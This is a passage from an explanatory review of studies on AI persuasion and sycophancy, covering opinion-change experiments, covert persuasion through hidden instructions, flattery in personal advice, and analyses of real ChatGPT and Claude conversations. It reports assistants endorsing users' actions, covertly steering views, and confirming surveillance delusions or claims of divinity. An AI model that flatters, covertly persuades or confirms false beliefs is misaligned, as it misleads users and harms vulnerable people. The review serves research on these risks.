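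The assistant was told to disagree, but its ratings changed more than people's did. On a five-point scale, they changed by 1.19 points on average after a standard debate, compared with 0.87 for people. The gap between person and assistant narrowed in 133 of 166 debates. The assistant moved further than the person in 89 of these, and the person moved further in 36. GPT-4o changed its position after 40% of emotional appeals, which fits the earlier tests in which a model gave up correct answers under repeated pressure from a simulated user.

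Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted. But the control group's ratings also changed, by 0.75 points, so the 0.12-point difference between the groups shows only that debating did little more than reading the opposing case. In Hackenburg and Tappin's experiments, a conversation with GPT-4.5 had an advantage of 3.6 points out of 100 over a written message, equivalent to about 0.14 on a five-point scale. The two results are therefore compatible, and groups of about 80 people are far too small to detect such a difference. Jiang and colleagues also counted changes in either direction, so a person who became more convinced of their original view counted as much as one who moved toward the opposing one.

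With personal information, the average change rose to 0.93 points for people and 1.48 for the assistant. The researchers take this as evidence that personalisation strengthens influence in both directions, but both increases could be due to chance.

### How long the changes last

Most of the opinion shift from a single conversation fades, but some of it often lasts. Hackenburg and Tappin's team contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. A nine-point shift would shrink to between three and four points.

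Warmer feelings toward political opponents faded faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made participants feel warmer toward them, with an effect of 0.46 on the same scale as above. A week later, the effect was about 0.15.

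Two other experiments found no decline in their effects after two weeks. One was the experiment on intellectual humility, which had 400 participants. The other, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), tested a chatbot that argued about moral judgments. Its result is fragile because it comes from about fifty people and was barely statistically significant after two outliers were removed. Neither Fisher and colleagues nor the autocomplete researchers checked whether their effects lasted.

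### Instructed persuasion and ordinary use

Researchers paid nearly all of these participants to discuss a political topic, often with an assistant instructed to change their minds. In ordinary use, a company that wanted to influence its users would have to wait for them to raise the topic or have its assistant raise it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people soon noticed.

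Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built their own assistant, with web search and a phone app, and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally, but at most once per conversation. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

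The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the effect of the hidden persuasion corresponds to a shift in support of 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the effect of the open conversation to a shift of 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the hidden influence built up over time.

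The assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income, and after five weeks it had mentioned it to only a third of the people it was supposed to influence. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app for all groups, but 40% of the targeted users still never saw a mention. This explains only part of why the effect was smaller than that of the open conversation. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did see a mention, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations for them, still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument, and some of the remarks were weeks old by the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately.

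Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their result is good evidence that a company could not covertly change many minds on an issue users seldom discuss. But the study covered only one issue, and the assistant otherwise behaved normally.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that voice conversations shifted people's opinions even when the assistant had no instructions to persuade, while opinions in the control group stayed very stable. *DeliberationBench* (2026) also tests models close to their default state, and compares the resulting opinion changes with those from deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue before giving their views. In both studies, the researchers arranged for people to discuss the issue.

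People who want help with a decision bring up the topic themselves. The assistant in the field experiment had few chances over weeks to mention basic income. The bookkeeper brought up her resignation in her first message and kept discussing it for five turns, so the scarcity of openings that limited hidden political persuasion does not protect her.

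## Experiments on agreement and flattery

By her fourth message, the bookkeeper has also told the assistant which way she is leaning. Experiments on personal conflicts suggest that the assistant's agreement would make her more confident in her plan, even if it is a bad one. But in an experiment on 30 other decisions, people who consulted a sycophantic assistant on average moved away from their first leaning.

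### How often assistants endorse what users do

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered, and compared the models' replies with the human ones. GPT-4o judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed or explicitly objected to what the user had done or planned to do.

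The article reports that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats this as "49 percent more likely." But the gap is in percentage points, as The Decoder also describes it. An appendix to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of 39% for people and between 77% and 94% for the models. The models' average is about 87%, which is 48 points higher than the human rate and more than twice as high. The figure of 49 seems to be an average of this gap and the gaps in two further tests.

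These rates cover only the minority of replies that took a clear position. Cheng and colleagues left out the rest because human raters could not classify them reliably. Across all replies in the preprint's table, people explicitly endorsed the action 12% of the time and objected 19% of the time. GPT-5 endorsed it 39% of the time and objected 4% of the time, while two of the smaller models endorsed it about as rarely as people did. Every model objected in at most 7% of replies. The human advisers may have been unusually blunt, though, since they were columnists and strangers whose comments had won the most votes.

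The second test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable." But a model that answered at random would also have sided with about half of the posters, so the test would need to include posts where the community sided with the poster to distinguish flattery from poor judgement.

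The last test consisted of 6,560 statements about lying, forging a signature and other potentially harmful acts. When the models took a position, they endorsed the act 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 took a clear position on only 8% of the statements. All of these models now have successors.

### Praise and blame in personal conflicts

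Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, the user had told relatives about a pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had recently had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that said they either were or were not in the wrong. In the third experiment, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

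The table shows how much higher or lower people rated themselves, on seven-point scales, if the assistant had taken their side.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

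The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about those conflicts than the assistant did. Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. A friendly tone made no difference to these judgements. Whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply also made no difference, although they trusted the writer more when they thought it was a person. Labelling advice as AI-generated therefore seems unlikely to weaken its influence.

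Participants who had imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read the sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Writing a message seems closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the instructions asked participants to explain why they were "in the right or in the wrong," so the messages may partly reflect whether they had accepted the reply's verdict.

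People rated the replies that took the user's side 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, people were also 13% more willing to use the assistant again for similar questions after such replies.

In the live chats, the sycophantic assistant mentioned how the other person might see things in fewer than a tenth of its replies, while the non-sycophantic assistant did this much more often. This difference may explain part of the effect, though the researchers did not vary it separately.

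The main weakness is that the assistant Cheng and colleagues call non-sycophantic was instructed, in the live chat, to view the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," whatever the user had done. The researchers had deliberately recruited people with conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either side, so this assistant must have condemned some people who had done little wrong. The experiment therefore compares praise with blame. If people would rate themselves at 4 without advice, 4.5 after praise and 3.5 after blame, the gap would be a full point, but flattery would account for only half of it.

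Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, explaining that people often read neutral replies as approval. They checked how GPT-4o and GPT-5 continued the same conversations without special instructions. Both models endorsed users about as often as the sycophantic version did, so the flattery was realistic, even if the replies it was compared with were not.

Some of the same researchers later compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*). After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one, and were no less willing to take the other person's perspective. The experiment had 1,099 participants,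 so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one seen in the live chat. It measured blame rather than willingness to apologise, so it does not contradict the earlier result, but it does suggest that the condemning assistant produced part of the original gap.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chat

Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattery with no advice. In March 2026, they had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30. They took the set from an earlier study so that they could not pick cases to suit their hypothesis. The decisions included how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a fund, how much tax someone owes, and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes 10% inflation. Most of the decisions involved real money.

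Before each decision, participants indicated which way they were leaning. They then went straight to the decision, talked to an ordinary assistant, or talked to one with added instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning. Each participant experienced all three conditions, on different decisions. The chats lasted about three minutes and ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Participants could edit the opening message, which described the problem and stated their leaning, before sending it.

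The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, and in each of the 30 tasks it flattered people on average. If people took its responses at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about one standard deviation apart. Chatting with the ordinary assistant reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth, and both groups moved toward the middle by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of these the change was at least marginally significant. Only one task showed a widening that was at least marginally significant. It asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Among 30 tasks, one such result could easily be due to chance.

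Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would drive the groups apart. Only 10% predicted that it would bring them together by as much as it did. However, Conlon and Schwardmann had just explained sycophancy to the experts and asked them to assume that the assistant was sycophantic, which probably made them more pessimistic.

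The figure of 0.22 may also overstate the effect. Three of the tasks had only two possible answers, so someone leaning toward "yes" could only stay with it or switch to "no". Even random changes of mind would therefore bring the two groups closer. When comparing the results with the experts' predictions, the researchers replaced the choices in these three tasks with participants' certainty that an option was right for them. The gap then narrowed by 0.13 standard deviations.

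In tasks with a correct answer, it was probably an improvement that people's answers moved closer together, since those who had talked to the ordinary assistant made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Gifts to a stranger have no correct answer to check against. If an assistant persuades a generous person to give less and a stingy person to give more, their choices become more alike, but not necessarily closer to what each of them values. In both kinds of task, though, participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves.

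The more sycophantic assistant used supporting arguments 77% of the time. With this version, the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chat, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The extra flattery cancelled the convergence but didn't drive people apart. This also rules out one explanation for the main result, that obvious flattery backfires and makes people reconsider. If it did, the more flattering assistant should have produced more convergence, but it produced less. Nearly three quarters of the experts who had correctly predicted convergence seem to have expected it because they thought flattery would backfire.

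Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant narrowed the gap between people mainly by giving them information. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the assistant mentioned more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. It did not narrow more when people chatted for longer or the assistant asked more questions, so extra time to think does not seem to be the reason. The balance of arguments also predicted people's choices better than the assistant's agreement did, and flattering language predicted them least. These are correlations, but they fit the researchers' model, described earlier, in which people discount flattery and keep the information.

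### Comparison with 102 other models

The result would matter less if most assistants were more sycophantic than the one in the experiment. So Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages for all 30 tasks, with each possible leaning, to 102 other models from 17 companies. The models included GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with added instructions. Sycophancy showed no upward trend among models released since 2024.

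The comparison covers only each model's first reply. In the *FIGS* tests described earlier, most sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so a model that starts out balanced may not stay that way. The researchers also found no arguments on either side in 27% of cases and counted these as evenly balanced, which pulls the models' scores toward the middle. The comparison is therefore evidence that the experimental assistant was typical at the start of a chat, but weaker evidence that ordinary assistants are harmless in long chats.

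### Political opinions and relationship problems

Two other sets of experiments seem at first to support the warnings about flattery. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots. The experiments covered four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

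According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the design also included a chatbot without special instructions and a control group that chatted about cats and dogs, so the results can be compared with ordinary use. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and that even specially instructed ones changed attitudes only some of the time. The results of the political experiments are therefore closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's own than the headline finding suggests, since only the specially instructed chatbots made people more extreme.

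The two teams also agree on what causes these effects. Rathje and colleagues attribute the change in attitudes to a one-sided selection of facts, and people's enjoyment of the chat to validation. If that is right, removing an assistant's compliments would make it less pleasant, but its advice would not be much safer unless its selection of arguments also changed.

In a study published in October 2026, Braden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to each choose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them. Participants discussed it with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model in its default state. Lee (2026) describes this design in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose agreeable AI").

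People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which the researchers took as a sign that they were working harder on the problem. People liked and enjoyed the default chatbot about as much as the validating one, and engaged with it about as deeply.

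Lee summarises this as evidence that people learn more from being challenged, but the study measured whether they felt they had learned more. Longer messages are also ambiguous evidence, because people whose chatbot disagrees with them have more to defend. As Lee describes it, the experiment shows that an ordinary assistant gives people much the same experience as a deliberately agreeable one. It does not show which of the three chatbots led to better decisions about a relationship.

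### Why the findings differ

The four projects used different comparisons and measured different things.

| Project | Topic | Compared with | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | An assistant that blamed the user | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | A disagreeing chatbot, a standard one and an unrelated chat | Extremity and certainty of attitudes |
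| Hall and Hart | Relationship problems | A challenging chatbot and a default one | Enjoyment, perceived learning, effort |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 varied decisions | No chat | Choices, most with money at stake |

The choice of comparison group probably explains the largest part of the conflict between the findings. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart with the more sycophantic assistant than with the ordinary one. If the researchers had left out the no-chat group, they could have accurately reported that sycophancy drives people apart. Although more sycophancy is worse than less, sycophantic advice can still be better than no advice.

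The right comparison depends on the question. A company deciding how to train its assistant needs experiments that vary the amount of flattery, because these show what happens when the assistant flatters less. Anyone deciding whether to consult an assistant at all, or claiming that assistants are making people's decisions worse, needs experiments with a control group that doesn't chat with one.

The strength of the flattery also differed. Cheng and colleagues' assistant always had to find the user's actions reasonable, whereas more than a third of the arguments from Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant went against the user's leaning. Yet each team presents evidence that its assistant was typical. Both can be right because they measured different things. An assistant that tells a user he did nothing wrong, but also gives him two good reasons to call his sister, would count as endorsing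 his behaviour even though its arguments were fairly balanced.

The difference between stated intentions and actual choices matters less than it might seem. People who say they won't apologise may do so later, and nobody checked whether Cheng and colleagues' participants did. But some of the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied were also hypothetical, such as which car to lease and whether to support the inflationary policy, and they still found no type of task in which advice pushed people apart on average. Real stakes did not guarantee serious thought either, since many of the payments were a few dollars or less.

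The topic may matter more. An assistant can know tax rules that the user does not, so even a flattering reply can contain useful information. When a user asks about a quarrel, nearly everything the assistant knows about the other person comes from the user, so it has less to add. An account that already favours the user also gives it more to agree with. The other person may be getting the same reassurance from their own assistant.

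Conlon and Schwardmann found about as much convergence in moral tasks as in others. But their moral tasks asked questions such as how to share a prize between two strangers, and they accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or relationships are involved. The bookkeeper's problem includes both kinds of question, so the assistant may correct her estimate of how long her savings will last and, in the same reply, strengthen a one-sided view of her manager.

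None of these experiments compared people who talked to an ordinary assistant about a real conflict with people who did not chat about it at all. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether ordinary assistants make quarrels worse or help people calm down and apologise.

### Whether users want more agreement

Cheng and colleagues infer from their participants' ratings that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because people trust sycophantic chatbots and return to them. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, and chose them when given the option.

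Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, for three turns each, in random order and without labels. When asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easier to talk to than the challenging one, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

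Conlon and Schwardmann instead found a slight preference for the ordinary assistant over a more sycophantic version. After each chat, participants rated the assistant and said whether they wanted the same one for a later decision. The researchers carried out this choice for a random 1% of people. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. These results are good evidence against a strong demand for extra flattery in such tasks, but the effects are too small to show that people dislike it.

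These results are compatible because the studies compared different amounts of agreement. Most people seem to prefer an assistant that agrees with them to one that argues or stays neutral, but they don't like an already agreeable assistant any better when it agrees more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be close to the level of agreement that users like best. Hall and Hart's results fit this, since people enjoyed the default chatbot about as much as the validating one. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the underlying model tended to agree with users, so the researchers created the neutral assistant by running the model's replies through a second step that removed validating language. Participants were therefore comparing flattery with an assistant less validating than most people are used to.

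How much agreement people like may also depend on what they want from the conversation. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic assistant scored higher than a neutral one for emotional support and for recognising people's strengths, but not for practical advice. Someone estimating the tax on a bonus needs the right number more than sympathy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic assistant gave the right answer less often and mentioned fewer facts, so participants may have marked it down for being less informative rather than for flattering them.

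People might also turn to assistants most often in the situations where flattery does the most damage. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by asking participants, before most decisions, whether they would rather chat about this task or a later one. Participants were more interested in advice on complicated problems and those with a correct answer, and less interested in advice on moral ones. They were no more interested in advice on tasks where the assistant did less to bring people together. But the tasks did not include breakups or family quarrels, which many people take to assistants.

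If users like roughly the current amount of agreement, companies have little reason to change it, which would explain why the 102 models showed no trend. But competition may not keep every model at that level. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made it agree with users much more, even though the results of a trial with users had looked good.

Users' preferences also depend on whether they recognise flattery and how they judge it. They can recognise it very well when asked directly. In tests of a questionnaire called *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. Yet participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people described the assistant as objective or fair about as often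 when it had been told to side with them as when it had been told to blame them. Someone who wants an impartial opinion may therefore choose a flattering assistant because it seems impartial.

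## Records of real conversations

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose what people discussed or told the assistant how to behave. Records of real conversations show what people ask when nobody has set them a task, and how assistants reply without a researcher's instructions. One team used these records to count how often users take up an assistant's suggestions. Another looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions, and a third examined how people phrase personal questions.

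### Suggestions at the end of a reply

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected 825,000 turns from 300 ChatGPT users, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. The users requested their own histories under European data protection law and donated them for a small payment. They had not been writing for researchers, because the conversations had already taken place. They were heavy users, though, with at least 100 conversations each, and most were under 35.

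GPT-4o labelled each ChatGPT reply together with the user's next message. The labels recorded whether the reply ended with a question or suggestion and, if it did, whether the user went along with it, either by accepting the suggestion or by supplying the requested information.

Users followed a direction proposed by the model in 18.3% of turns. In another 24.6%, the model proposed a direction that the user did not follow, and in the remaining 57.1% it proposed nothing. Users therefore followed about 43% of the proposals.

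Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, users followed at least one of ChatGPT's proposals, such as an offer to draft a resignation letter, in about 11% of conversations. Afterwards, the share rose to almost 50%. Such offers seem to have gone from occasional to routine. The analysis stops in October 2025, so it does not cover the newest models.

The same labels cover offers that change someone's plans and questions that the assistant needs to ask. The bookkeeper counts as steered if she accepts the offer of a letter she had not thought of writing, and also if the assistant asks whether the problem is the pay, the work or her manager and she answers "the manager." That answer does narrow the conversation, but a traveller who tells ChatGPT which airport he is leaving from only makes a useful reply possible. If newer models simply asked more clarifying questions, the figures would rise in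 the same way.

GPT-4o also made many mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 50 conversations by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and GPT-4o's steering labels matched theirs in 75% of cases. The 25% error rate is larger than the 18.3% of turns in which users supposedly followed a proposal. Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out, but the exact percentages are not very reliable. The researchers' agreement with each other was 0.83 on a scale that subtracts agreement by chance, whereas the 75% includes it. This is evidence against Karnam and colleagues' suggestion that people found the labelling almost as hard as GPT-4o did.

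Labelling errors matter more when a single turn is enough to classify a whole conversation. If GPT-4o wrongly marked 5% of turns as followed, it would misclassify 40% of ten-turn conversations in which the user followed no proposal. Conversations with proposals became longer after GPT-4o's release, which Karnam and colleagues take as a sign that successful steering keeps people talking. But longer conversations also contain more chances to follow a proposal and more chances for a labelling error. The rise from 11% to 50% is probably real, since the share of individual turns without any proposal also fell, but it may be overstated.

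The researchers also labelled the role users gave ChatGPT. Users followed at least one proposal in 42.3% of conversations where they treated it as a companion, 34.4% where they treated it as an assistant that carries out tasks, and 25.3% where they treated it as an adviser. People seeking advice may be more selective than people seeking company. However, 43% of the companion conversations were role play, in which following a suggestion may just mean continuing a story.

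Users disclosed personal data in about 60% of the conversations where they followed a proposal, compared with about 40% of those where they only declined proposals. This difference follows partly from the definition, because answering a request for information counts as following a proposal and often requires disclosing personal data. The difference is therefore weaker evidence that steering leads users to disclose private information than it first appears.

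### Conversations that could disempower users

Accepting a suggestion can be harmless or useful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which it might be harmful. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

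Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, illustrates this with someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give her false ideas about how well she suits other roles, which would distort her view of reality. She might begin to put titles or pay above the creative fulfilment she cares about, which would distort her value judgements. Or she might send a cover letter Claude wrote that stresses qualifications she is not confident in, which would distort her actions.

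A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. A conversation has reality distortion potential when the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming a suspicion without evidence. It has value judgement distortion potential when the user hands over moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person, and action distortion potential when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to that partner. The last two can be present even when Claude's advice is sensible, for example when a user regularly lets it decide what is right.

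Sharma and colleagues applied these definitions to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe." To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of individual transcripts.

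| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1.7% | 0.41% | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | 1.4% | 0.48% | 0.048% | None found |
| Action | 2.1% | 0.88% | 0.017% | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare, at about one conversation in 1,300 for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. But at the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Among moderate cases, handing over actions was the most common type. A severe rating for actions required users to outsource many decisions in different parts of their lives, which few people do in one conversation.

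In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, Claude also looked for signs that it had happened, which the researchers call actualised disempowerment. It found signs of actualised reality distortion in about 720 conversations, or a tenth of those with moderate or severe potential for it. In these, users appeared to adopt false beliefs and sometimes acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Signs of actualised action distortion appeared in about 270 conversations, or 2% of those with moderate or severe potential for it. Typically, a user had sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it, with some users writing afterwards that "it wasn't me."

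These figures probably understate how often distortion occurs, because they depend on users revealing it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude, and someone who still believes a false story does not know there is anything to report. The lack of observed cases of actualised value distortion is especially weak evidence that it does not occur, since people may take years to realise they have adopted someone else's priorities.

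The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so a "moderate" from Claude would count as within one level whether the human chose "mild" or "severe." The screening model also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Sharma and colleagues accept that their method gives a broad picture rather than exact rates. The study also covers only Claude, and other assistants behave differently and have different users.

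### Topics and warning signs

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. An average across all conversations therefore understates the problem for people asking about relationships.

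Anthropic's later study of personal guidance shows a similar pattern for sycophancy. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the rates are 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for spirituality, compared with 9% overall. These percentages are higher partly because they cover only requests for guidance and count any sycophantic behaviour. Spirituality also featured in the most serious cases of reality distortion potential, in which Claude affirmed users' claims to be prophets or divine beings.

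Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors," which might make disempowerment more likely but are not themselves disempowerment. About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Users showed severe emotional attachment to Claude in one conversation in 1,200, severe reliance on it in one in 2,500, and severe "authority projection," such as addressing Claude as a master or a god, in one in 3,900.

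Disempowerment potential generally rose with the severity of each factor, and so did the share of conversations with signs of actual distortion. This does not establish that vulnerability or attachment causes the distortion, because the same model rated everything from the same transcript and the categories overlap. For example, a user who writes "tell me what to do" shows signs of both treating Claude as an authority and handing over an action. The factors may still be useful warning signs, because an assistant can notice that someone is in crisis before giving advice.

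### Why false beliefs escalated

Most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential became more extreme as they went on. In one group of severe cases, users took everyday events such as technical glitches or social media activity as signs of surveillance. Claude agreed with their suspicions, using words such as "CONFIRMED," and over 30 to 50 exchanges the stories grew to include colleagues, relatives and intelligence agencies.

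A false belief can grow in this way because each confirmation becomes a premise for the next claim. A user who has accepted that a glitch was surveillance has reason to ask who ordered it, and the assistant's answer becomes another supposed fact to explain. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users spiralled similarly, as the bot's support strengthened the opinion they voiced next. In the Claude conversations, too, the most common mechanism was agreement with what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare.

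Conversations in which users handed over judgements or actions usually escalated less. A user who asks whether she was wrong to shout at her husband receives a verdict, and may then ask whether he was wrong to leave the room. The second question is no more serious than the first, and the first answer need not make the second more extreme. Someone who wants help with dating messages asks for a message, sends it, reports the reply and asks for another. He depends on Claude at every step, but he may never hand over anything more important than the next message. However, a substantial number of the conversations about actions did escalate.

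This explanation fits the summaries, but the evidence is indirect. Claude used descriptions of groups of conversations to judge how the conversations progressed, and the researchers then weighted each group by its size. The severe category also selects for elaborate beliefs, which take many messages to build. Some users may have been developing a delusion anyway and would have elaborated it in a diary or on a forum.

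A stable conversation can still do harm, because a single message can end a relationship. A false belief that grows over 50 exchanges at least gives the assistant 50 chances to question it and the developer a pattern to detect. However, Anthropic says its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may therefore miss patterns that develop over many turns.

### The trend, the ratings and the training signal

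Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The increase began shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but continued over several months, so the new models are unlikely to fully explain it. A shift toward personal topics cannot fully explain it either, because the share also rose within the topics with the highest rates. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. When models make fewer basic errors, people complain less about such errors, and personal conversations then make up a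 larger part of the conversations that are rated.

Anthropic says that sycophancy declined from one generation of models to the next, while disempowerment potential rose in the rated conversations. Both can be true, because a less sycophantic assistant can still write every message for a user who asks it to. The company also says that users in these conversations mostly sought the assistant's judgment themselves, asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and usually accepted the answer.

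For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential also received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs, but it stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

The drop is partly a result of how distorted actions and judgements were identified, because the signs often included regret, and people who regret following advice naturally rate it badly. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative, since they suggest that a developer who relies on user ratings will get no warning about its most deluded users. But the ratings do not prove that users prefer disempowering answers, because there is no comparison with how the same people would have rated a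 more cautious reply.

Training on such ratings could make assistants more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's training signal had this effect. They used a preference model (the kind of reward model described earlier) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers wrote 3,600 invented conversations with Claude's help and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one 32 times, and another Claude model classified the answers. The preference model then selected the answer it scored highest from increasingly large sets of these answers. If it rewarded disempowerment, the share of disempowering replies among its selections would rise as the sets grew.

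The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. The preference model neither pushed Claude toward such replies, as raw user ratings might have done, nor steered it away from them. It sometimes chose a disempowering reply even when a better one was available. The result is only a rough indication, because the conversations were artificial and the classifier sometimes rated replies differently when they offered the same advice. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants less of this behaviour has to train against it specifically.

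### Asking an assistant to settle a personal question

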